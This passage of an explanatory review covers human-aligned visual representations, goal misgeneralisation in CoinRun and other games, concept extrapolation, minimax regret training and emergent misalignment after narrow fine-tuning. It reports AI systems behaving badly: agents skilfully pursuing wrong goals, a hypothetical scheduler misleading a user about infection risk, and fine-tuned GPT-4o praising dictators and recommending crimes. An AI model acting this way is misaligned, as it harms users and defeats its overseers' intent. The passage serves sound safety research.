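2. They ran the teacher on the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs and sorted the transformed activations into 500 clusters with k-means.
3. They assembled ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher supplied soft labels, which are the probabilities that each of the three pairs is the most similar.
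4. They fine-tuned other networks, the students, to produce the same probabilities.

In the first step, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how people's answers to each triplet would divide, and fitted the teacher to those probabilities so that it would reflect people's uncertainty as well as their choices. They also penalised any W that did more than rescale the activations evenly, so that images that were close neighbours would mostly stay that way.

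The last step is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs. Both networks turn their similarities into probabilities with

probability of pair ij = e^(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all three pairs).

The temperature τ controls how evenly the probability is spread. It was 1 for the teacher and 100 for the students. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's, the loss for a batch of B triplets is

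L = (1/B) Σ Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

The inner sum runs over the three pairs in a triplet and the outer sum over the triplets. Together they measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The last term penalises the student's weights θ for moving away from their values before fine-tuning, θ₀, which helps preserve what the student had already learned.

For example, suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7 for fox and cat, 0.2 for fox and starfish, and 0.1 for cat and starfish, while the student gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same pairs. Without the penalty, the loss is about 0.34. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the loss falls to about 0.02, and the student now picks the starfish as the odd one out, as most people do.

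### What changed in the students

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on Levels, a new data set of odd-one-out judgments they collected from 473 people. The table shows how often five student models of the same size matched the majority choice.

| Images in the triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories (coarse distinctions) | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
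| All from one category (fine distinctions) | 46–63% | 60–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–90% | 93–94% | 89% |

The students improved most on coarse distinctions. Their scores also exceeded the agreement between people, which is possible because of how agreement was calculated. Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers compared each person's choice with the majority choice of the other four. If four people pick the starfish and one picks the cat, agreement is 80%, but a model that picks the starfish scores 100%.

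The students' representations changed accordingly. A standard image classifier had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After AligNet, it placed them closer to other animals. The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On coarse distinctions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

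The researchers tested whether the new representations generalised better by training linear probes on them. With one labelled image per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and data set. It also improved for every student on BREEDS, a set of tests in which the training and test images show different varieties of the same category. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

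The study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), reports more mixed results on other kinds of distribution shift. Accuracy rose slightly on average for blurred or noisy images and for drawings and sculptures, but fell slightly for the SigLIP students. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on several variants of ImageNet and sometimes got worse, although it still improved on most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests. The benefit may therefore shrink as the original networks get better.

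### Human judgments or extra training?

An AligNet student has had more training than the original network, and it has learned from a strong teacher. Either could improve its generalisation without the human judgments. A good control is a second student trained in the same way by the same teacher before the teacher is fitted to the human judgments in THINGS. If those judgments matter, the fitted teacher's student should generalise better than the control.

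Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this control. For agreement with people, the result is clear. The table gives accuracy on the coarse distinctions in Levels.

| Student and its original training | Original | Unfitted teacher | Fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43% | 54% | 66% |
| SigLIP (matching captions to images) | 47% | 52% | 68% |
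| DINOv1 (images only) | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 57% | 49% | 69% |

Fitting the teacher to people added 10 to 19 percentage points. In another test, 49 people rated pairs of images on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Their ratings correlated with the similarities in the version with the fitted teacher (0.64) but not with those in the other (−0.12).

For one-shot classification, most of the improvement came from the teacher and the distillation method. The fitted teacher produced the better student in 80 of 110 combinations of student and data set. The difference was small, but too consistent to be easily explained by chance (p < 0.01). The 32 improvements out of 40 therefore reflect the whole procedure, and human judgments account for only a modest part of them. The choice of triplets also mattered, since students trained on random triplets did substantially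 worse than those trained on triplets from the clusters.

The evidence on distribution shift is less direct. When the researchers fine-tuned the teacher network on AligNet, it improved slightly on BREEDS, although it had no stronger network to learn from. They take this as a sign that the human judgments helped, but practice at separating clusters could also have helped. Running the unfitted-teacher control on BREEDS and ImageNet-A would distinguish between the two explanations.

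Even the unfitted teacher had learned from captions that people wrote, so it already reflected many human categories. The control measures what the THINGS judgments added. Researchers could test whether the added structure has to be human by fitting a teacher to equally consistent judgments of another kind, such as which two images are closest in colour.

### Why very low agreement might also help

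Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, offer a theory of how agreement with people affects learning from a few examples. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a horse than to a chair?" The student interprets each answer using its own representations. If student and teacher disagree about a fraction ε of such comparisons, each answer is like a bit sent over a noisy line that flips it with probability ε. The useful information per answer is

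C = 1 + ε log₂ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. With no disagreement, C is 1. At 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers, and at 30% about 8.4 times as many. At 50%, the answers are useless. At 90%, however, the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, with the worst learning at medium agreement.

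Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with people, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The five models that agreed most with people learned best from a few examples, and the five that agreed least tended to do better than five in the middle. Robustness followed the same pattern. When the researchers measured agreement by the correlation between the models' similarity scores and people's, average accuracy on ImageNet-A was 60% for the top five, 10% for the middle five and 31% for the bottom five.

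These groups also differed in other ways, such as how well the models had learned ImageNet. After a correction for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between robustness and distance from average agreement were only 0.11 to 0.24. The test also matches the theory only loosely. The theory predicts a low point where a model and people disagree on half of the comparisons, but the test looked for one at the average agreement of the 491 models. Some models with low agreement may have succeeded for reasons the theory leaves out. For example, all the models of the BEiT design had very low agreement and learned well from few examples.

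Still, the results suggest that a small increase in agreement with people may not help. The relationship was also weaker for pictures of clothes, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the pictures used to measure agreement. For problems such as protein folding, Sucholutsky and Griffiths would rather have a model's representations match the laws of physics than human intuitions.

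### Learning what people value

Similarity matters even more when a learner's mistakes do harm. A household robot reprimanded for stealing sweets should be able to infer that stealing a purse is also wrong, without having to try it. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studied this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were.

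A simple learning program then made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions, and received roughly the human rating of the action it chose. It predicted the rating of an action from its similarity to those it had tried:

ŷ = k*ᵀK⁻¹y.

Here y lists the ratings so far, K holds the similarities between the tried actions, and k* holds their similarities to the new action. Suppose the program has tried only stealing sweets, which people rate 20 points below neutral. If the similarity between stealing sweets and stealing a purse is 0.9, the program predicts that people will rate stealing a purse 18 points below neutral. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts a rating only 2 points below neutral, and may well try stealing a purse.

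The researchers took the similarities from different language models and kept them fixed. Programs whose similarities were closer to people's got higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning from 25 of the actions and when choosing among the other 25. The pattern held for most of the ten qualities that people rated, including honesty and fairness, but for an action's difficulty, closer agreement did not reliably help with new actions. Human-like representations also do not help with every task. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the number of characters in each description, similarity in length worked better than human similarity.

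The researchers also gradually shifted each model's similarities towards people's, and the program's results improved for every model. This is better evidence that the similarities caused the improvement than a comparison between different models would be. But people may rate two actions as similar partly because they consider both wrong, so the human similarities could contain some of the moral judgments the program was supposed to learn.

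When large language models chose the actions themselves, they made very few immoral choices, and the correlation with their average rating was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy for models already trained to follow human preferences. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the study provides little evidence about learning the values of people elsewhere.

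### Do such models learn as people do?

A network can generalise more accurately without generalising more like a person. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) compared 86 networks with people on two learning tasks. In one, 91 people delivered pictures of objects to two cartoon dinosaurs and had to work out which objects each dinosaur liked, based on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the objects were. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures to earn points, and the points each picture earned depended on the same properties. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalise on every trial.

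For each network, the researchers trained a linear model on its activations for the pictures a person had already seen, then used this model to predict the person's next choice. Networks trained to match images with captions predicted people's choices best. Three methods designed to make networks more human-like did not consistently improve on the original networks. One of them was gLocal, a forerunner of the first step of AligNet, which should have had an advantage because it had learned from THINGS judgments, and the researchers had used these to construct the tasks.

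Two of the methods, including gLocal, raised average accuracy on the tasks. This fits the AligNet results, since a network that learns the rule faster than a person will be right on trials where the person is still making mistakes. Demircan and colleagues did not test AligNet, which might do better, but their study is a reason to doubt that matching people's similarity judgments is enough to make a network learn new categories as people do. Different measures of human likeness can also conflict. Networks that relied on the same parts of an image as people tended to predict people's choices worse (a correlation of −0.48).

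Human-like representations might also be easier for people to interpret. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, tested this with sparse autoencoder features from a range of vision models. They showed people what a feature responded to and asked them to predict where it would activate in a new image. A model's agreement with people on fine distinctions did not predict how accurate these predictions were, but this agreement was high for all the models, so it could hardly have explained differences between them. Agreement on coarse distinctions was more closely related to interpretability. AligNet improves coarse distinctions most, so it might make features easier to interpret. To establish this, researchers would have to repeat the test on the same network before and after AligNet, because a comparison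 between different models is not enough.

### Accuracy under shift and safety

When a misclassification can cause harm, a model's accuracy on data unlike its training data is part of its safety. A train's warning system must recognise people on the tracks in clothes and postures that its training pictures did not include, and BREEDS tests something similar. Even after AligNet improved its score, a standard ImageNet classifier still misclassified about 85% of the photographs in ImageNet-A. Such tests also cover only the shifts that researchers thought to include, and the condition that makes a "saferous" system dangerous could be one that nobody considered.

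People's similarity judgments are an imperfect guide to their concepts. Most people say that a dog altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, but they would probably pair its picture with a raccoon's in an odd-one-out task. A network trained on such choices could make the same mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments are flawed, sometimes contradictory, and vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that a model trained on human data may reproduce or amplify people's social biases.

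Good categories also don't determine what a system will do with them. In the program that Wynn and colleagues studied, the predictions are proportional to the ratings, so if someone reversed every rating around the neutral point, the same human-like similarities would help the program find harmful actions just as efficiently. Even an agent that receives the right ratings throughout training can learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same ratings.

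## What happens when an agent pursues a concept other than the intended one?

An agent that has learned the wrong concept may carry out the wrong task skilfully. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that lead to reward. In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. The game generates as many levels as researchers need, so they can test an agent on levels it has never seen. But the coin was always at the far right, so researchers couldn't tell from these tests whether the agent had learned to get the coin or just to reach the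 end of the level.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin placed randomly. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Go to the wall" was another unintended rule that fitted the training, because the coin had always been next to a wall. To find out whether the agent had learned this rule instead of "run to the right", the researchers built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

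The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The two parts had therefore learned different concepts from the same rewards, and neither was the intended one.

Other games produced similar results. After learning to find a yellow line in a maze, an agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, an agent earned rewards only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

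### Right reward, wrong goal

These are cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, the CoinRun agent can meet it without containing any representation of a goal.

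An agent that competently pursues the wrong concept can do more harm than one that is merely incompetent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully, incurring repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It did so even though it could observe its own rewards and therefore had the information it needed to stop.

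A wrongly specified reward can lead to the same behaviour as goal misgeneralisation. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, thinking this amounted to getting the coin. The agent would have run past the coin just as the real one did, but it would have done well by the designers' measure.

| Failure | What the agent does when the coin moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|
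| Loss of capability | Gets stuck or dies | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Runs skilfully past the coin | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | Runs skilfully past the coin | High |

The distinction matters because correcting the reward doesn't help if the reward was already right. But both problems can occur in the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and it can be hard to tell which one has occurred. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the reward was wrong.

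A wrong goal can also be hard to distinguish from a loss of capability. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree, a readable set of yes-or-no questions. The goal and the lava around it never moved in training, and the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal in general. Tests with a moved goal confirmed this. The paper presents the case as goal misgeneralisation, but the agent got stuck when the goal moved, which looks more like a loss of capability.

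A language model can misgeneralise from a handful of examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early DeepMind model, ten dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of unknowns before working out a sum. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

None of this shows how common the problem is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation but not elsewhere, a training process that could return any capable agent may return one with the wrong goal. The tank example has the same structure, with labels instead of goals. The proof establishes only that this failure is possible, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to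 produce it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It uses more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments, aiming to predict from an agent's training how it will behave in new environments.

### Do shared concepts have to come first?

If an agent has no concept of a coin, it can hardly be trying to get one. Rane and colleagues make a general argument of this kind in *Concept Alignment*. Most work on making AI safe concerns values, but they think concepts have to come first. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

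1. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand the world.
2. An AI system may have different concepts, even if it uses the same words.
3. If it does, it will misjudge what people value or apply their values to the wrong things.
4. People and AI systems therefore need shared concepts before they can share values.

An adult sharing juice with a child who still confuses volume with height illustrates the first premise. Both may want equal shares, but they will disagree about which division is equal. For the second, Rane and colleagues cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They say the car had no concept of someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk.

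Shared concepts are not sufficient. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned to arrange Alice's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when they always met in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that Alice prefers video calls but keeps booking restaurants, and even misleads her about the risk of infection. The argument is only that shared concepts are necessary, so such cases don't refute it.

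The third premise is easier to attack. An adult can predict that the child will complain about the short, wide glass, and pour the juice accordingly, without giving up the concept of volume. So a system may not need to share a person's concepts if it models them accurately.

It is also unclear how much agreement is enough. Rane and colleagues accept that people's concepts differ (one person may think of a red apple and another of a green one) and that people often have to clarify in conversation what they mean by words such as "democracy". They would be satisfied if people and AI systems understood each other as well as people understand one another. The argument is more plausible on this weaker reading, but it no longer requires agreement on concepts to come first, because people often work out what they mean and what they want in the same conversation.

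### Inferring what someone wants and what they know

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, turn part of the argument into a mathematical model. They use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers the rewards that person is pursuing. If ζ is the observed behaviour and R a possible set of rewards, then

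P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R).

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer usually assumes that the person knows how the world works and plans accordingly, apart from some random error. But people often plan with a simplified picture of the world, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. Their observer therefore infers the rewards R and the construal T̃ together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

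In their example, Alice wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer sees her choose the bakery once when it is on the street, and the restaurant twice when the bakery is in the courtyard. Suppose also that 95% of the time, people go to the place they like best among those they think they can reach, and that the four explanations in the table are equally likely before these observations.

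| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked building? | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building considers only the two rows marked "yes" and concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who considers all four rows is 91% confident that she prefers the bakery. Without the street visit, even the second observer would think the restaurant more likely, because Alice's behaviour would fit a love of fast food as well as ignorance of the building.

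Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃).

Here γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and T is how the world really works. The limit grows quickly as γ approaches 1, so small misunderstandings could matter a great deal over a long period. The limit is less informative for large misunderstandings. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, mistaking an unlocked door for a locked one gives a limit of 180, but the total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20.

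The simulations are therefore better evidence that the problem is real. Rane and colleagues replaced the city with grids in which some blocks had light blue squares that a person could walk through. When the simulated person didn't know the squares were passable and preferred a goal that was blocked in two out of three grids, the standard observer confidently inferred the wrong preference. The observer that also considered construals inferred the correct one.

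They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each simulated person preferred. In the difficult case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98–99% in the other three. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint observer's (0.97) than with the standard observer's (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions had told participants that some people might not notice the light blue squares, so the experiment shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

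The observer in the simulations had the same help, because the researchers had programmed in the one misunderstanding that mattered. They acknowledge that this would not be enough in the real world, where people can misunderstand countless things. Alice's problem is also closer to ignorance of a fact than to having a different concept. The model supports the claim that a system can misread people's values if it misjudges how they see a situation, but it doesn't show that the system has to see the situation in the same way.

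### Why optimisation makes small errors worse

Unlike a system that only sorts the cases it is given, a system that tries to get the best possible result seeks out unusual ones. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns the concept of a screwdriver from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make screwdrivers. Tiny screwdrivers might be the cheapest to make, so if the learned concept includes them, the system may produce screwdrivers too small to use. Size is left unconstrained in this example, and they quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective leaves out some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

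Suppose a system's learned concept of a screwdriver is wrong about only 1 in 1,000 possible designs. The concept accepts these designs, but they are all useless, and they cost less than any real screwdriver. If the system were tested on sorting random designs, it would be right 99.9% of the time. But if it searches 10,000 random designs for the cheapest one its concept accepts, the chance that it finds at least one useless design is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, and it will then choose a useless design.

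In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) connect such failures with Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Selecting for a high score on a proxy for the real goal also selects for the difference between the two.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. A more accurate model of the world makes the agent less likely to fail through incompetence, but if its estimate of reward is wrong, the agent also becomes better at achieving the wrong goal.

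An agent can also create unfamiliar situations by doing its job. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

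### Asking when the surviving concepts disagree

A system could avoid acting on the wrong concept by asking a person about doubtful cases. Taylor and colleagues discuss a variant of active learning, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner answers only when every concept that fits the data it has seen gives the same answer, so it would ask about an American tank in sunshine.

The learner's answers are safe under the same conditions as with Mitchell's version spaces. It asks only about cases on which the surviving concepts disagree, so every answer eliminates at least one of them. A learner that starts with N concepts therefore asks at most N − 1 questions.

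This guarantee is useful only if N is small. A learner that considered all 2⁸¹ concepts for the pack of cards would need a label for every card it had not seen. Efficient methods exist only for simple hypothesis spaces. If the intended concept isn't in the space, the remaining concepts can all give the same wrong answer.

A neural network doesn't store a list of the concepts that still fit its training data. Shah and colleagues suggest approximating such a list by training several networks and asking a person when their outputs differ. But if all the networks are biased toward simple features, they may all learn to classify by brightness and give the same answer for a photo of an American tank in sunshine, so the person would not be asked. Shah and colleagues also warn that a system that acts only when all its networks agree may be too cautious to be useful.

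### Conservative concepts

When nobody can answer its questions, a system can treat every doubtful case as outside the concept. Taylor and colleagues call the result a conservative concept and suggest defining it as the set of unambiguously positive cases. In the tank example, Soviet tanks in sunshine are the only cases that fall under all four remaining concepts, so the conservative concept is "Soviet and sunny".

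If the intended concept is among the survivors, a conservative concept accepts nothing that the intended one would reject. This would suit the screwdriver factory, which can leave out odd designs and still make plenty of ordinary screwdrivers. A conservative concept would be a poor choice for a system that warns people of Soviet tanks, because it would miss every tank that arrived in cloudy weather.

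A concept can also be too conservative. If the system considers every possible concept that fits its examples, the only objects that count as screwdrivers under all of them are the 10,000 it has already seen. It can't copy any of these exactly, so it can't make any screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues want a concept between this extreme and the simplest one that fits. They say it isn't clear what counts as reasonably conservative, or whether there is a single natural answer.

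They also consider training a second system to detect differences between new screwdrivers and real ones, so that the first learns to make convincing ones. But detecting small differences may be much easier than avoiding them. For example, a system without exactly the right shade of paint could never pass the test, even if its screwdrivers worked perfectly.

### Concept extrapolation

Some concepts have to be extended when the world changes. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient's heart could stop without the other two following. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests the surgeons for multiple deaths. They call the separation of features that used to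 go together model splintering, and the task of extending a concept to the new situation concept extrapolation.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, thinks that unlabelled data from the new situation can help. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes pictures with one digit above another, where the two digits always match in the labelled pictures. A classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any of the hundreds of curves that make them up. If the unlabelled pictures include a 0 above a 1, they show that the top and bottom digits can differ, so the system should consider those two possibilities. If the left and right halves of digits vary separately instead, it should consider different possibilities. The unlabelled pictures suggest which concepts to choose between, but not which of them people intended.

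*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses a related method for classification. It trains one network to produce several classifiers that fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data, then uses a little more information to choose between them. The tests included the water bird pictures, altered so that the background predicted the label perfectly.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the game CoinRun, using an algorithm called ACE. They trained the agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward. By comparing these with the training levels, ACE produced two possible goals, one matching "reach the right-hand end" and the other "get the coin".

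A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For another version, a person looked at a typical picture of each goal and chose the correct goal. This agent then trained on the new levels, rewarding itself according to the chosen goal. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 levels and compared them with a simple program that always moved to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
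|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent's small advantage over the simple program may come from avoiding monsters and holes. The ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

Even so, the best agent failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, goes too far. Unlike the standard agent, this agent also practised on the new type of level, which may account for some of the improvement. ACE is proprietary, which makes the results hard to check, and the researchers tested it on only one game. The method also requires the system to explore the new situation before it does any harm by acting on the wrong goal. In the podcast, Armstrong says that no theory guarantees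 that concept extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail, and that researchers will mainly have to find out by experiment.

### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

If trainers can reward the agent in new situations, they can prevent many of these failures more directly. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. But this approach requires someone to know which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) presents a training approach that searches for the informative levels automatically.

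The regret of an agent in a level is the reward that the best possible agent would get there, minus the reward that this agent gets:

regret = V(best agent) − V(this agent).

The objective in standard training is to maximise average reward, whereas in minimax regret training it is to minimise the largest regret in any level. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese worth 1 point, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 points. So does a mouse that looks for the cheese but fails at random 1% of the time, so standard training does little to favour one over the other. But when the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse has a regret of 1, while the second mouse's expected regret is at most 0.01 in every level.

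Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this comparison in general. If training finds an agent whose average reward is within ε of the maximum, and at most a fraction ε of the levels distinguish the goals, that agent may pursue the wrong goal. But if training brings the agent's largest regret in any level within ε of the minimum, its average reward will be within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle behave perfectly in every level, so the minimum regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on average.

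In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret while the agent trains. In one version, PLR, the adversary keeps a collection of these levels and reuses them often. In another, ACCEL, it also makes small changes to them. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary training on random levels, using three maze games.

- In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed the cheese to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels. All the regret methods succeeded with 1%.
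- In a maze where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough even for ordinary training.
- In a version of the keys and chests game, ordinary training again needed about 10%, but it did better than ACCEL when ACCEL had to estimate regret from experience.

The last finding shows the importance of estimating regret accurately. The estimate used the best result the agent had achieved in a level. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom did well by chance, so its best result was too low and its regret looked smaller than it was. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best result, which another program calculated, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Such a program is rarely available outside simple games.

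The approach also depends on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state: trainers must be able to create levels that distinguish the goals, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The adversary can't find such levels if none can occur. ACCEL could succeed when the original training set contained none, but only if its changes could introduce them. In a maze, it is easy to check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For a language model, the cases that distinguish one goal from another may include requests on which people disagree about the right response, so the reward could be least reliable in the cases that matter most for training.

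## Why does narrow fine-tuning change broad behaviour, and can the concept behind it be removed?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on almost any subject. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions and 6% of responses to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

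A control experiment used nearly the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable programs for a security course. Models fine-tuned on these examples showed little of the broad misalignment.

### A coding habit or a character?

The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who writes insecure code, not just a habit of writing it. If it had learned only the habit, both sets of examples should have had much the same effect, and the habit wouldn't explain advice to commit crimes. Language models learn from texts by many kinds of author, and they can predict a text better if they represent what its author is like. Someone who slips a flaw into a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

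Suppose a careful programmer leaves a flaw like this in 5% of programs and a malicious programmer leaves one in 50%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten, so three of them turn odds of a thousand to one against into even odds. But if the user asked for a flawed program, both programmers would supply one, and the odds would stay the same. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever makes the examples more probable, and a malicious character makes unrequested flaws more probable, although fine-tuning does not literally calculate these odds. As in goal misgeneralisation, the examples fit both a narrow concept and a broad one, which lead to different answers only on other questions.

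### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside GPT-4o, whose activations they could access because they work at OpenAI. They first showed that the effect was not limited to code. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects also caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

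Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. The model received only a score, which was higher for incorrect answers. A score carries much less information than a written example, so the researchers think training drew on a representation that the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

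To find this representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They compared the features' average activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the model with each. Ten features stood out. Adding any of them to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. This is evidence that the features influence the models' behaviour as well as represent something.

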